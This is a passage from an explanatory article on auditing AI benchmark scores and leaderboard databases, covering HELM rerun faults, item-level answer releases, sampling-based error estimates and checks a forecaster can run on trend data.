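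Pythia's official scores on a reasoning benchmark were zero because all its recorded answers were empty. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the software treated as the end of the answer. In the rerun, which used different software, Pythia's answers contained text and its scores were low but above zero. A similar fault left Qwen3.6's answers empty in the cybersecurity tests that Berriche and colleagues audited.

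Some disagreement is harmless. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, official and new scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. The test's settings make the answers partly random. If a model has a chance *p* of getting a question right on each run, two runs agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

With a *p* of 4%, that comes to 92%, so the disagreements don't require any fault.

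IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says the rerun's results "aligned nicely" overall. That is fair, but the three models are small and old, so the rerun can't show how common such faults are in the scores forecasters use now.

### Releasing answers to individual questions

Batzner and colleagues could diagnose these faults because HELM had published individual answers. Had HELM published only average scores, Pythia's zero would have looked like a weak result. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that everyone who publishes scores should release the individual answers too. It presents OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

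Such data can help find bad questions. For each question, the paper calculates the correlation between whether a model gets it right and how well the model does on the rest of the benchmark. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84, so strong models usually got it right and weak ones usually didn't. Others had correlations near zero or negative. A low correlation can mean a wrong answer key, but the question may also be ambiguous or test a different skill, so a person still has to read the question.

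The method can also show that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. On a test of basic deduction about which animals fear which, 1,000 questions fell into three groups, largely according to whether the correct answer was sheep, wolf, or one of mouse and cat. Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name.

One objection to publishing the questions is that developers could train models on them. The paper suggests delaying release and restricting access, which would reduce that risk but also delay outside checks. Releasing answers is a reasonable check but unproven so far, because the paper doesn't measure whether it lowers the number of wrong entries in a database.

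### How to audit a database by sampling

Anyone with access to the sources can estimate a leaderboard's error rate from a random sample. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* entries is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean audit:

$$e = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 random entries can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. The table gives the upper limits for samples that contain errors.

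| Errors found | 100 entries | 300 entries | 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

A random sample from even a good database will often contain errors. If 0.5% of entries are wrong, 300 random entries will all be correct only 22% of the time. An auditor who wants to show that the error rate is below 1%, even if the sample contains one error, needs to check about 475 entries and should choose that sample size before starting.

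A practical audit could work like this:

1. Save a copy of the database and let a computer choose the rows at random.
2. Write down what counts as an error, including how much rounding is acceptable.
3. Open the original source rather than another leaderboard, and check the model version, benchmark, metric, score and date separately.
4. Ask someone else to review the apparent errors, since about half of those in Keseler and colleagues' check turned out not to count.

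The limits in the table assume that the auditor notices every error in the sample. If the auditor catches only 80% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 means the error rate is likely below about 1.25%, not 1%.

An overall error rate can also hide a bad contributor. About 71% of the runs in Every Eval Ever come from alphaXiv, so a random sample of 300 runs would include about 213 from alphaXiv and 87 from other contributors. If all 300 were correct, the error rate among the other contributors could still be as high as 3.4%. A forecaster who relies mainly on those contributors should sample their entries separately.

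### What a forecaster can do alone

The most useful check for the effort is to *compare the newest and most influential entries with their sources*. Errors in the latest record move a forecast far more than errors in the middle of a series. To find other influential entries, a forecaster can remove each entry in turn, refit the trend and see how far the forecast date moves. For the ECI, a sensible list would be the last three record-setting models and the two anchors. If each has 10 scores, checking all 50 entries would take less than seven hours at the eight minutes per table that Park and colleagues' experts needed. Recent models that narrowly missed the record are also worth checking, since a score that is too low can keep a model out of the series.

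Next, the forecaster can *refit the trend without each source in turn*. The OpenEval paper does something similar with 122 models on MMLU-Pro, leaving out one developer at a time, and finds that its estimates for the questions stay fairly stable. For a forecast, the spread of dates across the refits shows how much the forecast depends on any one source. A source here should mean whoever ran the test, so if three leaderboards copied scores from one announcement, the forecaster should remove all the copies together. Otherwise the remaining copies will hide the dependence, as the second version of GPT-4 did when Costa left out one model at a time. If the trend can't be fitted without one organisation's results, the forecaster should say so beside the forecast.

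Refitting doesn't reveal an error that affects every source, so the third step is to *add an error term shared by all entries*. Making each entry's own margin of error wider isn't enough, because a shared error doesn't average out. A simple version of the trend is

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha+\beta t_i+(s+d\,t_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

where α is the starting level, β is the real growth rate, *t* is the date and ε is the error in one entry. The terms in brackets are the shared error, with *s* moving every score equally and *d* making the error grow over time. The data can't separate *s* from α or *d* from β, so the forecaster has to choose plausible sizes from other evidence. One guide is Ho and colleagues' comparison, in which models looked about 3 ECI points better on the benchmarks that developers report.

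Suppose the ordinary uncertainty in a forecast date has a standard deviation of 3 months. Suppose also that the shared error may have grown by about 2.5 points, in either direction, over the two years of data. In the earlier example of eight quarterly records rising 15 points a year, that adds about 4 months of uncertainty. If the two are independent, the total is

$$\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5 \text{ months}$$

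Finally, the forecaster should *freeze the data and cite the version* by saving the downloaded file and publishing it with the date and the version of each benchmark and any index. This takes a few minutes. It comes last because it doesn't correct anything in the current forecast, but it helps whoever later updates the forecast work out whether a model's score changed because of a new test run, a corrected benchmark or a new way of calculating the index.
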